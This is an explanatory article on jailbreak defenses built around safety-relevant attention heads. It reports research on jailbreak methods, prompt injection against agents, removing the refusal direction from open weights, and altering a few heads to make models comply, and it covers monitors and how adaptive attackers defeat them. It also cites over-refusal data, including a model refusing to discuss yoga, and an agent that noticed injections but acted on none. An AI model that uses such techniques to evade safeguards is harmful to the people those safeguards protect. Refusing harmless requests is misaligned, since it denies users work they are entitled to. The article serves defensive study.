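# Defenses that monitor or reinforce safety-critical attention heads

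## Attention heads, refusal and jailbreaks

Defenses that monitor or reinforce safety-critical attention heads aim to stop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, from helping with harmful requests. Developers train these models to refuse such requests, but people get around the training with prompts called jailbreaks. An attention head is one of many small units inside a model that carry information from one part of a text to another. In some models, a few heads respond strongly to harmful requests and contribute heavily to refusal. Researchers call these safety heads, although different search methods identify different heads. The defenses either monitor these heads for signs of a harmful request or try to keep them working under attack.

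### What an attention head computes

A model represents each token, which is a word or fragment of a word, as a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this list as a running sum, called the residual stream. The sum starts as a fixed code for the token, each layer adds to it, and the total after the last layer determines the model's prediction of the next token.

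A typical layer consists of a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that processes each token's vector separately. Only the heads move information between tokens. So when a model is about to begin its reply, attention heads have carried everything that the last token's residual stream contains about earlier tokens in the request. This is one reason to look for safety mechanisms in the heads. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two Meta models used in much of this research, each have 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all.

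Each head multiplies every token's residual-stream vector by three matrices learned in training. The results are a query, a key and a value for each token. To update token *i*, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token up to and including *i*, and divides by the square root of the key's length, *d*. These are the attention scores. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at token *i*. In symbols, with $x_j$ for the residual stream at token *j*:

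$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Because the weights must sum to one, raising one token's score lowers the weights of the others. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 3 reduces the first token's weight from 0.67 to 0.24, although its score has not changed. Extra text in a prompt can draw attention away from a harmful request in the same way. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) measured this effect during jailbreaks.

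In the formula, the query and key matrices appear only inside the weights $A_{ij}$, so they determine which positions the head reads from. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what the head writes from those positions. A defense can therefore change where a head reads or what it writes without changing the other. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can measure one head's contribution separately from the rest.

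### Refusal training and the refusal direction

A model that has only learned to predict text has no strong habit of refusing. Developers add one afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjust its parameters to make those refusals more probable. In preference optimization they give it a better and a worse answer to the same request and train it to favor the better one. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, applied both methods to the same base models, along with a version of fine-tuning in which the training examples reason about whether a request is safe before answering it. They then tested each model on 420 harmful prompts, some plain and some disguised, and on 250 harmless prompts that sound risky. For Llama-3.1-8B the results were:

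| Training | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Preference optimization | 1.2% | 34.4% |

All three methods made the model safer, but they also made it refuse far more harmless requests. Plain fine-tuning improved safety the least and increased these refusals the most, so the extra refusals are not simply a result of making the model safer.

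Refusal training leaves a trace in the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream just after each instruction ended. At a given layer *l*, the refusal direction is the average over the harmful set *H* minus the average over the harmless set *S*:

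$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} x^{(l)}(t)$$

This gave one candidate for each layer and token position. For each of 13 open models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, the researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal while changing little else. When they erased this direction by subtracting from every residual-stream vector its component along *r*, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to answer them. Adding the direction made models refuse instead. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

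The direction can also be used to measure refusal. The larger the projection of a model's activations onto it, the more strongly the model tends to refuse, and projecting a single head's output onto it gives that head's contribution. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) used the value and output matrices to trace the direction from a middle layer back to heads in earlier layers.

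Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification, though. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and acknowledged that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability. Steering a model along any of these directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests, which partly justifies continuing to use a single direction.

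### Jailbreaks

Most jailbreaks keep the harmful request and change the text around it. Hu and colleagues sort them by where the added text goes. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated attack used in many experiments on safety heads, appends a suffix. Many-shot jailbreaking puts a long series of example conversations before the request. Other attacks surround the request with text, such as a story or a role-play.

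Attackers also differ in how they find jailbreak text. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a progression from handwritten prompts, to searches such as GCG that use the target model's internals and produce unreadable strings, to attacks in which a second language model writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt. The last kind doesn't need access to the target model's internals and produces text that looks like ordinary conversation.

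Some evidence connects suffix attacks to particular heads, though it comes from one small Qwen model and one adversarial suffix. Arditi and colleagues identified the eight heads that contributed most to the model's refusal direction. When they added the suffix to the prompt, these heads contributed much less, and their attention moved from the instruction to the suffix.

Jailbreaks remain a problem for the strongest models, though some resist them much better than others. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given domain. The estimate was below $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000.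 The models' safeguards include filters and monitors as well as refusal training. How often a model refuses direct requests is a poor guide to how well it resists jailbreaks. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine found that this leading Chinese model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% under one simple jailbreak.

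### Ablation

Researchers learn what a component does by ablating it, which means switching it off or altering it and seeing how the model's behavior changes. The crudest way to ablate a head is to set its output to zero. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) used two gentler methods in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, one that changes how the head reads and one that changes what it writes. Shrinking the query or key matrix almost to zero makes the attention scores nearly equal, so the head spreads its attention almost evenly over every token it can see. Shrinking the value matrix weakens what the head writes but leaves its attention pattern intact.

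Ablation experiments need a control because damage anywhere in a network might weaken refusal. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) includes one for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zeroing three safety heads raised an attack's success rate on one set of harmful requests from 16.0% to 34.0%, while the rate was 15.6% after zeroing three heads chosen at random. Ablating too many heads destroys the model's language as well as its safety. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report results only up to 200 heads because the output became incoherent or very short around that point.

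Two results prompted the defenses. Zhou and colleagues found that disabling only the most important head for each request raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered from 4% to 64%. Huang and colleagues found that disabling 50 heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct made it begin answering requests it had refused. If refusal depends on so few heads, an attacker needs to suppress only those heads, and a defender knows which ones to monitor.

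The component with the largest effect on refusal is not always an attention head. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem traced refusal in their versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that a single head position had the largest effect after plain fine-tuning, but an MLP block did after fine-tuning with reasoning.

### How researchers measure attacks and defenses

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack, as scored by a judge. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model, and the choice can greatly change the measured rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model checked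 whether the reply was specific and convincing. Many of the replies only translated the request back into English.

Attack success rates also depend on the number of attempts. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each independent try has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. Success rates from two papers are hard to compare unless both papers use the same judge and the same number of attempts.

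Over-refusal means refusing or flagging harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question with an alarming verb. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between the two (*r* = −0.03). Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% on a benchmark of borderline but harmless prompts. The model with the highest rate still produced unsafe content for 11.70% of toxic prompts, whereas Qwen-2.5-7B scored below 1% on both measures. A defense may lower the attack success rate by refusing more requests of every kind, so evaluations need to report over-refusal as well.

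Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, define white-box access as complete knowledge of the model: its parameters, its internal activations, and the gradients that show how a small change to the input would alter those activations. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read the responses. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it and may not need a jailbreak prompt at all. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from a model's weights and put the cost at under $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. Someone running a private copy can also leave out any external monitor, so monitoring mainly protects models that a provider hosts.

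An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack against it. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses this way and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although attack success rates had been near zero in most of the original evaluations. A low attack success rate on a fixed list of old jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a defense will withstand adaptive attacks.

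### The defenses and the disputes about them

Researchers have built four kinds of defense around safety heads. The first monitors the heads while the model processes a prompt and flags the prompt if the heads' activations indicate harm. The second changes the softmax attention weights as the model runs so that a harmful request keeps more of the model's attention. The third corrects the heads that jailbreaks exploit, for example by strengthening those that an attack suppresses. The fourth uses training, which can protect safety heads from later damage or spread refusal over many more heads so that losing a few weakens it less.

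Researchers still dispute whether the heads that these methods identify cause refusal or merely correlate with it. Even if the heads do cause refusal, a small classifier trained on a whole layer's activations, or a separate model that reads the prompt, might detect harm just as well. It is also uncertain how well the defenses work against adaptive attackers, and how much they increase refusals and worsen answers for ordinary users.

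## The case for monitoring: reading harmful intent from head activations

Supporters of monitoring argue that when a jailbreak succeeds, some components inside the model usually still respond to the harm, and the attack only stops their signal from producing a refusal. If they are right, a detector can read that signal while the model processes the prompt and block the reply before it starts.

A signal of harmful intent may survive a jailbreak, because the model can't give the attacker a useful answer without processing what the request is about. Song, Xie and Yin (2026), in *AISA*, argue that jailbreaks share the goal of eliciting harmful content, however different they look, and that this leaves detectable traces inside the model. A defender still needs to know where those traces are and how to distinguish them from those of a harmless request on the same subject. Yin and colleagues have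 studied the location of the traces in the most detail.

### Sorting heads by how they respond to attacks

Yin and colleagues noticed that the middle layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept writing strongly along the refusal direction even when an attack succeeded. To find which heads were responsible, they traced the refusal direction backward from a middle layer (layer 12 in Llama-3-8B, layer 14 in Llama-2).

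The tracing works because a head is a linear map once its attention weights are fixed. From an input vector *x* the head writes $W_O W_V x$, and the amount this adds along the refusal direction *r* is

$$\langle W_O W_V\, x,\; r\rangle = \langle x,\; W_V^\top W_O^\top r\rangle$$

The more closely *x* points along $W_V^\top W_O^\top r$, the more the head adds to refusal. The researchers calculated this input direction for every head in a layer and used the sum as the refusal direction for the layer below, repeating the step down to the first layer. To score a head on a prompt, they took its output at the end of the instruction, before multiplication by $W_O$, and computed its dot product with $W_O^\top r$ for that layer.

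This calculation follows only the paths that run through attention heads. It leaves out the MLP blocks and normalization. As written, it also leaves out the direct path, in which a head's output reaches the middle layer unchanged through the residual stream. The scores of early heads are therefore approximate.

The researchers collected scores on harmless instructions, on harmful requests that the model refused, and on jailbreak versions of those same requests that the model answered. About 10,000 attack prompts yielded only 378 matched pairs of a refused request and its successful jailbreak for Llama-2, and 176 for Llama-3-8B.

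For each head they then estimated the distribution of scores on each set of prompts and measured how far two distributions overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \int \min\big(p_1(s),\, p_2(s)\big)\, ds$$

Overlap ranges from 0, for distributions with nothing in common, to 1, for identical distributions. For two bell curves of equal width, an overlap of 0.5 means their averages are about 1.35 standard deviations apart.

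A head passes the first filter if its scores on harmful and harmless prompts overlap by less than 0.5, meaning that it responds to harm. The second filter compares the head's scores on plain harmful prompts with its scores on successful jailbreaks. If those overlap by more than 0.5, the attack has little effect on the head. If they overlap by less, the head is labeled adversarially compromised if its scores fall under attack and safety-aligned if they rise.

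Of the 416 heads analyzed in Llama-3-8B, 80 responded to harm and stayed stable under attack, 21 were adversarially compromised and 17 were safety-aligned. More than 60% of the compromised heads are in layers 0 to 3, while most of the safety-aligned heads are in layers 5 to 12. Llama-2 has a similar split.

The exact counts are less reliable than the pattern because they depend heavily on the thresholds. Lowering both thresholds from 0.5 to 0.4 left Llama-3-8B with only 7 compromised heads and 8 safety-aligned ones, while raising them to 0.6 gave it 45 and 51. But the ranking of heads by overlap hardly changed when the researchers varied how heavily they smoothed the distributions.

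### What the surviving signal responds to

A head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so its score splits exactly into one contribution per token. Yin and colleagues used this to separate the effect of the original harmful request from the effect of the text the attacker added. For the words of the request, the median contributions of compromised and safety-aligned heads were both within 0.15 standard deviations of zero. For the attacker's text, the median contribution was about −1.5 standard deviations for compromised heads and +1.5 for safety-aligned heads.

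This explains how one prompt can suppress refusal in the early layers yet leave a strong signal in the middle ones. It also complicates the claim that the model still recognizes the harm. The extra activation in safety-aligned heads comes from the text the jailbreak wraps around the request, so these heads may be responding more to signs of manipulation than to the request itself. A monitor can use that signal too, but it might miss harmful requests in unfamiliar wrapping and flag harmless ones that resemble jailbreaks. The 80 heads that react to harm about equally with and without an attack are better evidence that the model still recognizes the request itself as harmful.

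### Altering the two kinds of head

To test whether the compromised heads matter for refusal, the researchers gave the model plain harmful requests and altered the heads' outputs. They subtracted 0.8 times each head's own refusal direction from its output, instead of setting the output to zero, because the subtraction pushes the head the way a jailbreak does. They began with a few heads and added more, counting how often the model complied.

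| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack pairs | 378 | 176 | 40 |
| Heads analyzed | 480 | 416 | 1,728 |
| Adversarially compromised heads | 20 | 21 | 62 |
| Safety-aligned heads | 19 | 17 | 83 |
| Compliance with 8 compromised heads altered | 81.6% | 95.0% | about 7% |
| Compliance with all of them altered | 83.7% | 99.5% | about 98% |

The two smaller models complied with almost none of these requests before the change. Altering the same number of randomly chosen heads raised compliance to only 4.0% in Llama-3-8B and 10.2% in Llama-2. The altered models also stayed coherent. Llama-3-8B refused a request for code that opens many TikTok accounts and scrapes videos when four heads were altered, but wrote a script when five were.

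Refusal depends on a similarly small fraction of the heads analyzed in the 70B model and Llama-3-8B. The 70B model needed about 40 of 1,728 heads altered (2.3%) to reach the compliance that Llama-3-8B reached with eight of 416 (1.9%). The 70B figures come from only 50 requests, and the unaltered model already answered about 6% of them.

These results show that pushing a few heads against refusal is enough to defeat it, but Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

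A second experiment used the same subtraction to suppress the safety-aligned heads while the model read successful jailbreaks. It measured the mean absolute activation of heads in the middle layers. In Llama-2 this was 0.397 on plain harmful requests, 0.222 under attack, and 0.181 under attack with the safety-aligned heads suppressed. In Llama-3-8B the figures were 0.0086, 0.0062 and 0.0053. The attacks removed 44% of the activation in Llama-2 and 28% in Llama-3-8B, and suppressing the safety-aligned heads cut the remainder by only 18% and 14%. Most of the remaining activation comes from other sources, which is a good reason for a detector to read more than the safety-aligned heads.

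### From head scores to a detector

Yin and colleagues' detector reads every component that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and it does not use the labels. It needs one pass of the prompt through the model.

1. **Project.** Take each component's output at the end of the prompt and calculate its dot product with the middle-layer refusal direction. This step doesn't use the traced-back directions.
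2. **Standardize.** Subtract the component's average score on harmless prompts and divide by its standard deviation on them, so that every component is on the same scale.
3. **Select.** Keep the components whose scores on known harmful and harmless prompts overlap by less than 0.3. The defender makes this selection once, in advance.
4. **Average.** Take the mean of the *m* highest standardized scores.
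5. **Compare.** Flag the prompt if the mean exceeds a threshold.

Suppose three selected heads have standardized scores of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0, and *m* is 2. The detector averages the top two scores to get 2.5, which is above a threshold of 1.8, so it flags the prompt. If a jailbreak lowers the third head's score from 1.0 to −2.0, the top-two average is still 2.5. An average over all three heads would drop from 2.0 to 1.0 and miss the attack. If the jailbreak suppressed the strongest head instead, the top-two average would drop to 1.5, and the detector would also miss the attack.

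A real detector uses far more scores. The Qwen-7B detector had a threshold of 1.802 and averaged the scores of 456 of 569 selected components, so an attack has to suppress many of them to lower the average.

The researchers call the method training-free because it uses no trained classifier, but it still needs labeled prompts for choosing the components, *m* and the threshold.

They tested the detector on ten datasets and compared its macro-F1 with that of each model's own behavior, counting a refusal as a detection. An F1 score combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged, and macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for harmless prompts. Macro-F1 rose from 0.506 with the model's own refusals to 0.860 with the detector for Qwen-7B, and from 0.470 to 0.853 for Gemma-2-2B. Llama-3-8B, which already refuses more reliably,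 gained less, from 0.797 to 0.888.

These averages weight each dataset by its size, and SALAD-Bench, a collection of attack prompts, supplies about 40% of the total. Qwen-7B's score on SALAD-Bench rose from 0.437 to 0.985. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, its score rose from 0.404 to 0.666, and Gemma-2-27B's barely improved (0.423 to 0.437). The detector is much better at catching curated attacks than at moderating everyday conversation. It also raises many false alarms on harmless prompts chosen to look harmful. With Llama-3-8B, it flagged 58% of a set of such prompts, although the model alone refused even more of them.

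The comparison with refusals somewhat favors the detector, because the researchers tuned its threshold on labeled prompts and nobody tuned the model's refusals that way. A fairer test on Qwen-7B compared it with two other detectors that need no training. It scored 0.856, against 0.741 for Gradient Cuff, which uses gradients of a refusal measure, and 0.611 for CAST, which compares the model's activations with a stored pattern.

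An operator can also split the score by token to see why the detector flagged a prompt. One test prompt asked for the full script of a copyrighted film by setting the request in a "magical realm" without rules. In each of three models, words such as "script" and "movie" raised the score, while the words that set the scene had mixed effects.

### Training classifiers on individual heads

A detector that projects activations onto the refusal direction uses only one kind of evidence. The alternative is to train a probe, a small classifier that learns from labeled examples which patterns in a head's activations indicate harm. In *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained probes for models that accept images as well as text. These models are easy to jailbreak because an attacker can put the harmful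 part of a request in the image. In one example, the image carries the caption "illegal online gambling operation" and the text only asks for detailed steps to perform the activity shown.

The researchers first trained a separate probe on each head, using a tenth of a benchmark of such prompts. More than half of the heads reached 80% accuracy, which made it hard to identify the special ones. They then cut the training data to a couple of examples. Most probes failed, but those on a small group of heads still reliably separated harmful from harmless prompts over 20 random draws. A probe can learn from so few examples only if the two kinds of prompt produce very different activations in that head.

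The full method starts with one harmful and one harmless example, trains a probe on every head, and checks the average accuracy of the best ones on separate data. If the accuracy is too low, it adds another pair. One or two pairs were usually enough. The defender then takes a larger set of examples, joins the selected heads' activations for each example into one long vector, and trains a logistic regression on these vectors. Logistic regression multiplies each number in a vector by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability of harm.

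The detector runs as the model prepares its first output token. If it flags the prompt, the system adds a warning with an instruction to refuse, and the model starts again. On the image benchmark, this cut the attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 87.21% to 3.57%, while the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 95% to 90%. Attack success rates for two other models fell about as much, from 77.74% to 4.77% and from 91.85% to 3.46%.

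Zheng and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the reply contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". The warning tells the model to reply with such a phrase, so this scoring method favors the defense. The detector's accuracy on data it wasn't built for is better evidence of its quality. They tested the selected heads and the trained classifier on VLGuard, a dataset in which the harm may lie in the image, the text or both. Accuracy was 88.6%, about ten percentage points lower than with a detector trained on VLGuard itself.

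The language model's heads are useful here because they combine information from the image and the text. A classifier that read only the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the image, reached up to 94% accuracy on the original benchmark, where all the harm is in the picture, but 50% on VLGuard, no better than guessing. The detector that read the language model's heads scored 98.42%.

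The researchers also tested the detector on photographs with no visible harmful content, whose pixels an attacker had altered to make the model comply with harmful requests. The detector cut attack success from 66.17% to 1.29% on one set, ADV-64, and, without retraining, from 65.11% to 7.26% on another, ImgJP. The sets contained only 100 and 60 altered images, and the attacker calculated the alterations against LLaVA alone, without accounting for the detector.

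Song and colleagues applied the same approach to text-only models in February 2026. They train a probe on each head's output at the last token of the prompt, keep the 16 most accurate probes, and average their probabilities into a risk score. Below a score of 0.4, the model answers normally. Above 0.85, the system forces a refusal. Between those scores, it makes refusal words more likely as the score rises. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the detector averaged 92% accuracy across 13 datasets, about the same as GPT-5-mini. It did worse on datasets with harder distinctions, such as one that pairs forbidden questions with harmless prompts that sound similar (79%).

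More surprisingly, the probes worked nearly as well on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had been deliberately made unsafe, an "uncensored" one and a "dark" one tuned for forbidden material. On the dark model, the full defense lowered the average harmfulness of replies to one set of harmful requests from 2.4 to 1.0 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. Song and colleagues conclude that models acquire an "intrinsic safety awareness" in pretraining, before any refusal training, and that later tuning doesn't remove it.

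The data support the weaker claim that a probe trained on labeled examples can pick out dangerous subjects from the model's representation of a text. Any capable language model has to represent what a text is about, whether or not it treats the subject as dangerous. The researchers cite as further evidence that probes trained on different versions of the model learned similar weights, but one would expect this anyway, because the versions share most of their parameters and the probes had the same training data. These points don't make the detector less useful, but they do make a successful probe weaker evidence of surviving recognition than activity along the model's own refusal direction. The reported accuracy is also for an attacker who doesn't know what defense is in place.

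### Reading where heads attend

All the detectors described so far use the outputs of attention heads. Others use the attention weights, which show which tokens each head attends to. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreak prompts draw attention away from the harmful request and also change attention in consistent, localized ways, rather than disrupting it everywhere. Because these changes are consistent, a classifier can learn to detect them.

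*AttentionDefense* (Siska and Sankaran, 2025) measures how much a model attends to its system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the user's text. The idea is that a jailbreak has to override those instructions, which should shift the model's attention to them. The detector puts a short instruction before the user's prompt, such as one to refuse any request to disregard or overlook information, and runs both through a small separate model, Microsoft's Phi-2. Phi-2 generates one token, and the detector records how strongly each head in the last layer attends from that token to each token of the instruction. With 32 heads and a 20-token instruction, this gives 640 numbers. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, then uses these numbers to label the prompt.

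Siska and Sankaran set the threshold so that more than 99% of flagged prompts were jailbreaks. At that setting the detector had an F1 score of 0.86, so it caught about three quarters of the jailbreaks. The score was the same on well-known jailbreaks and on 577 new ones that a team of AI agents wrote for the test. A classifier that used OpenAI's text embeddings, which represent the meaning of the prompt, did almost as well on the known jailbreaks (0.85) but fell to 0.67 on the new ones. This is good evidence that attention carries information about an attack that isn't in the meaning of its words. However, the harmless prompts in the test were ordinary search questions, which are easy to tell apart from jailbreaks.

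The detector's performance depends heavily on the model it reads. With Phi-3.5-mini, which is newer and has had safety training, it scored only 0.62 and caught fewer than half of the jailbreaks. If safety training strengthened the signal, the score should have been higher. The wording of the instruction also matters. Some wordings produced no clear difference between jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and a developer who changes the instruction has to generate the training data again.

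Several newer detectors apply the idea to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that a model reads while working for someone else. The best known is Attention Tracker (Hung et al., 2025). As *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) describes it, the method gives each head a focus score, which is its attention to the user's instruction divided by its total attention to the instruction and the outside material. It keeps only the heads whose average score is much lower on example attacks than on harmless prompts. The gap must exceed four standard deviations of the harmless scores plus four of the attack scores. The method then averages these heads' scores on a new prompt and raises an alarm if the result is too low.

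Kawasaki and Lee measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is chance. Attention Tracker averaged 0.97 on short, single-turn injections and 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads long outputs from its tools. On AgentDojo, the focus scores of harmless and malicious inputs largely overlapped. In a small Qwen model, about 42% of heads moved the other way, attending more to the user's instruction during an attack. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards these heads.

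Kawasaki and Lee therefore gave every head a positive or negative weight based on how well its focus separates attacks from harmless inputs. This version reached 0.94 when trained on AgentDojo, but only 0.62 when trained on the synthetic examples that Attention Tracker uses. The AgentDojo sample contained just 51 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, the heads that reveal an attack in a short prompt apparently differ from those that reveal it in an agent's long working context, so a defender has to choose them again for each setting.

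*Heads of Security* (2026) reports a similar division of labor in models with learned controls on attention to untrusted text. Most heads learned to attend less to this text, but a minority learned to attend more, and these appear to help the model detect injections.

Recognizing an attack and obeying it are different events, and detectors differ in which of them they track. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested this with 2,000 injections on each of two recent open models, scoring the attacks that worked separately from those that failed. They compared Attention Tracker with several other signals. One was PIShield, a probe trained to detect injected text from the residual stream. Another was J-Lens, which translates a model's internal state into words that it may be about to use, such as words for an attack. The AUROC results were:

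| Signal | Qwen3.6-35B, attack worked | Qwen3.6-35B, attack failed | Gemma-4-26B, attack worked | Gemma-4-26B, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

Attention Tracker was best at catching the attacks that worked. To follow an injected instruction, a model has to draw on the injected text as it begins its reply, and attention weights measure that directly. Catching successful attacks matters most for a monitor, since failed attacks do little damage.

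The other two rows are harder to reconcile with the monitoring view. If successful attacks left recognition intact, its signals should be about as strong when an attack works as when it fails. In both models they were weaker when the attack worked, and J-Lens was close to chance on the attacks that succeeded against Gemma. The successful injections may have had subtler wording, and an injected instruction need not be harmful in itself, so the result doesn't carry over directly to jailbreaks. Yin and colleagues found strong signals in jailbreaks they had selected because they worked.

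A 2026 study by Dong and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Tembey, also gives direct evidence that a model can recognize an attack and still go along with it. The study examined 634 steps in which an agent running on Qwen3-8B encountered an injection and a probe detected it. In 47% of these steps, the model explicitly noted the risk but took no defensive action. A monitor able to stop the agent could have prevented harm in such cases.

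## The case for restoring attention to the harmful request

A monitor can flag a jailbreak, but something else has to stop the reply. Another kind of defense tries to make the model itself refuse. Chat models usually refuse a harmful request that stands alone, and most jailbreaks keep the request and add text around it. Supporters of this approach argue that the added text draws the model's attention away from the request, so the model reacts less strongly to the request. If they are right, restoring that attention should let the model's refusal training work again.

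### Attention slipping

Hu and colleagues named this loss of attention "attention slipping". To measure it in one head, they add up the attention weights that the last token of the prompt places on the tokens of the harmful request, *R*. They do this once with the jailbreak text in place and once without it. The attention rate is the ratio of the two sums:

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} A_{ni}^{\text{jailbreak}}}{\sum_{i \in R} A_{ni}^{\text{plain}}}$$

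A rate of 0.3 means that the head gives the request 30% of the attention it gave when the request stood alone.

Any added text takes some attention, so a rate below 1 doesn't prove that the attacker's wording matters. The experiments with GCG, the automated suffix attack, separate wording from length. Hu and colleagues ran it for 2,000 steps on 100 harmful requests and four models: Gemma2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The suffix stayed 60 tokens long, and only its contents changed. In Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate across heads fell from about 0.8 at the start to about 0.3 at the end. The 60 extra tokens can explain the drop from 1 to 0.8, but the further drop must come from the tokens that GCG chose. The rate also fell sharply in the other three models.

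An experiment by Arditi and colleagues on a small Qwen model supports restoring attention to the harmful request. They compared an adversarial suffix with random ones as a control. In the eight heads they studied, the adversarial suffix drew far more attention away from the instruction and suppressed the heads' output along the refusal direction far more.

Hu and colleagues then looked at two attacks that use readable text. AutoDAN evolves the wording of a prompt, and many-shot jailbreaking uses example conversations, eight in this case. These attacks offer no clear path from a failed prompt to a successful one, so the researchers started with finished jailbreaks and replaced a random share of the attacker's text with the letter "x". The more of the text they left intact, the more often the attack worked and the lower the attention rate was. This is weaker evidence than the GCG result, because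 replacing the text also destroys its meaning, which could stop the attack by itself. *Feint and Attack* (Pu et al., 2025) also measures attention to sensitive words, as well as how widely a model spreads its attention, and uses the spread to detect attacks.

A loss of attention could be a side effect of a successful jailbreak instead of its cause. One way to check is to lower attention directly. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) did this to stop four Llama models from refusing harmless prompts that contain alarming words. It reduced attention to the words that triggered refusals and mildly suppressed some of the model's output scores. The models answered more of the harmless prompts but also more of the harmful ones, and harmful compliance rose more than it did with the study's other methods. This fits the idea that attention to such words helps cause refusal, although the change to the output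 scores may account for part of the effect.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) provides evidence from a different kind of model. It studies guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The researchers hid short harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text. As they lengthened the whole from about 250 words to 32,000, the average share of harmful passages that the guard models caught fell from 76% to 25%. When they filled the same length with copies of the harmful passage, the share fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length. In the six guard models they examined internally, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the harmless text grew. Nobody had optimized the surrounding text to deceive the models, so attention to a harmful passage can fall even without an attack.

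These findings don't show that lost attention is the whole mechanism. Yin and colleagues found that the attacker's text, rather than the words of the request, suppresses adversarially compromised heads, so the attacker's text may also push against refusal directly. Restoring attention could still help in that case, because any attention weight the request gains comes from other tokens, including the attacker's.

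### Attention Sharpening

The simplest way to counter attention slipping is to make attention less evenly spread. Attention Sharpening, Hu and colleagues' defense, divides every attention score by a temperature *T* below 1 before the softmax. When the model generates output token *t*, the new weight on prompt token *i* is

$$A'_{ti} = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{tj}\Big)\, \frac{\exp(s_{ti}/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s_{tj}/T)}$$

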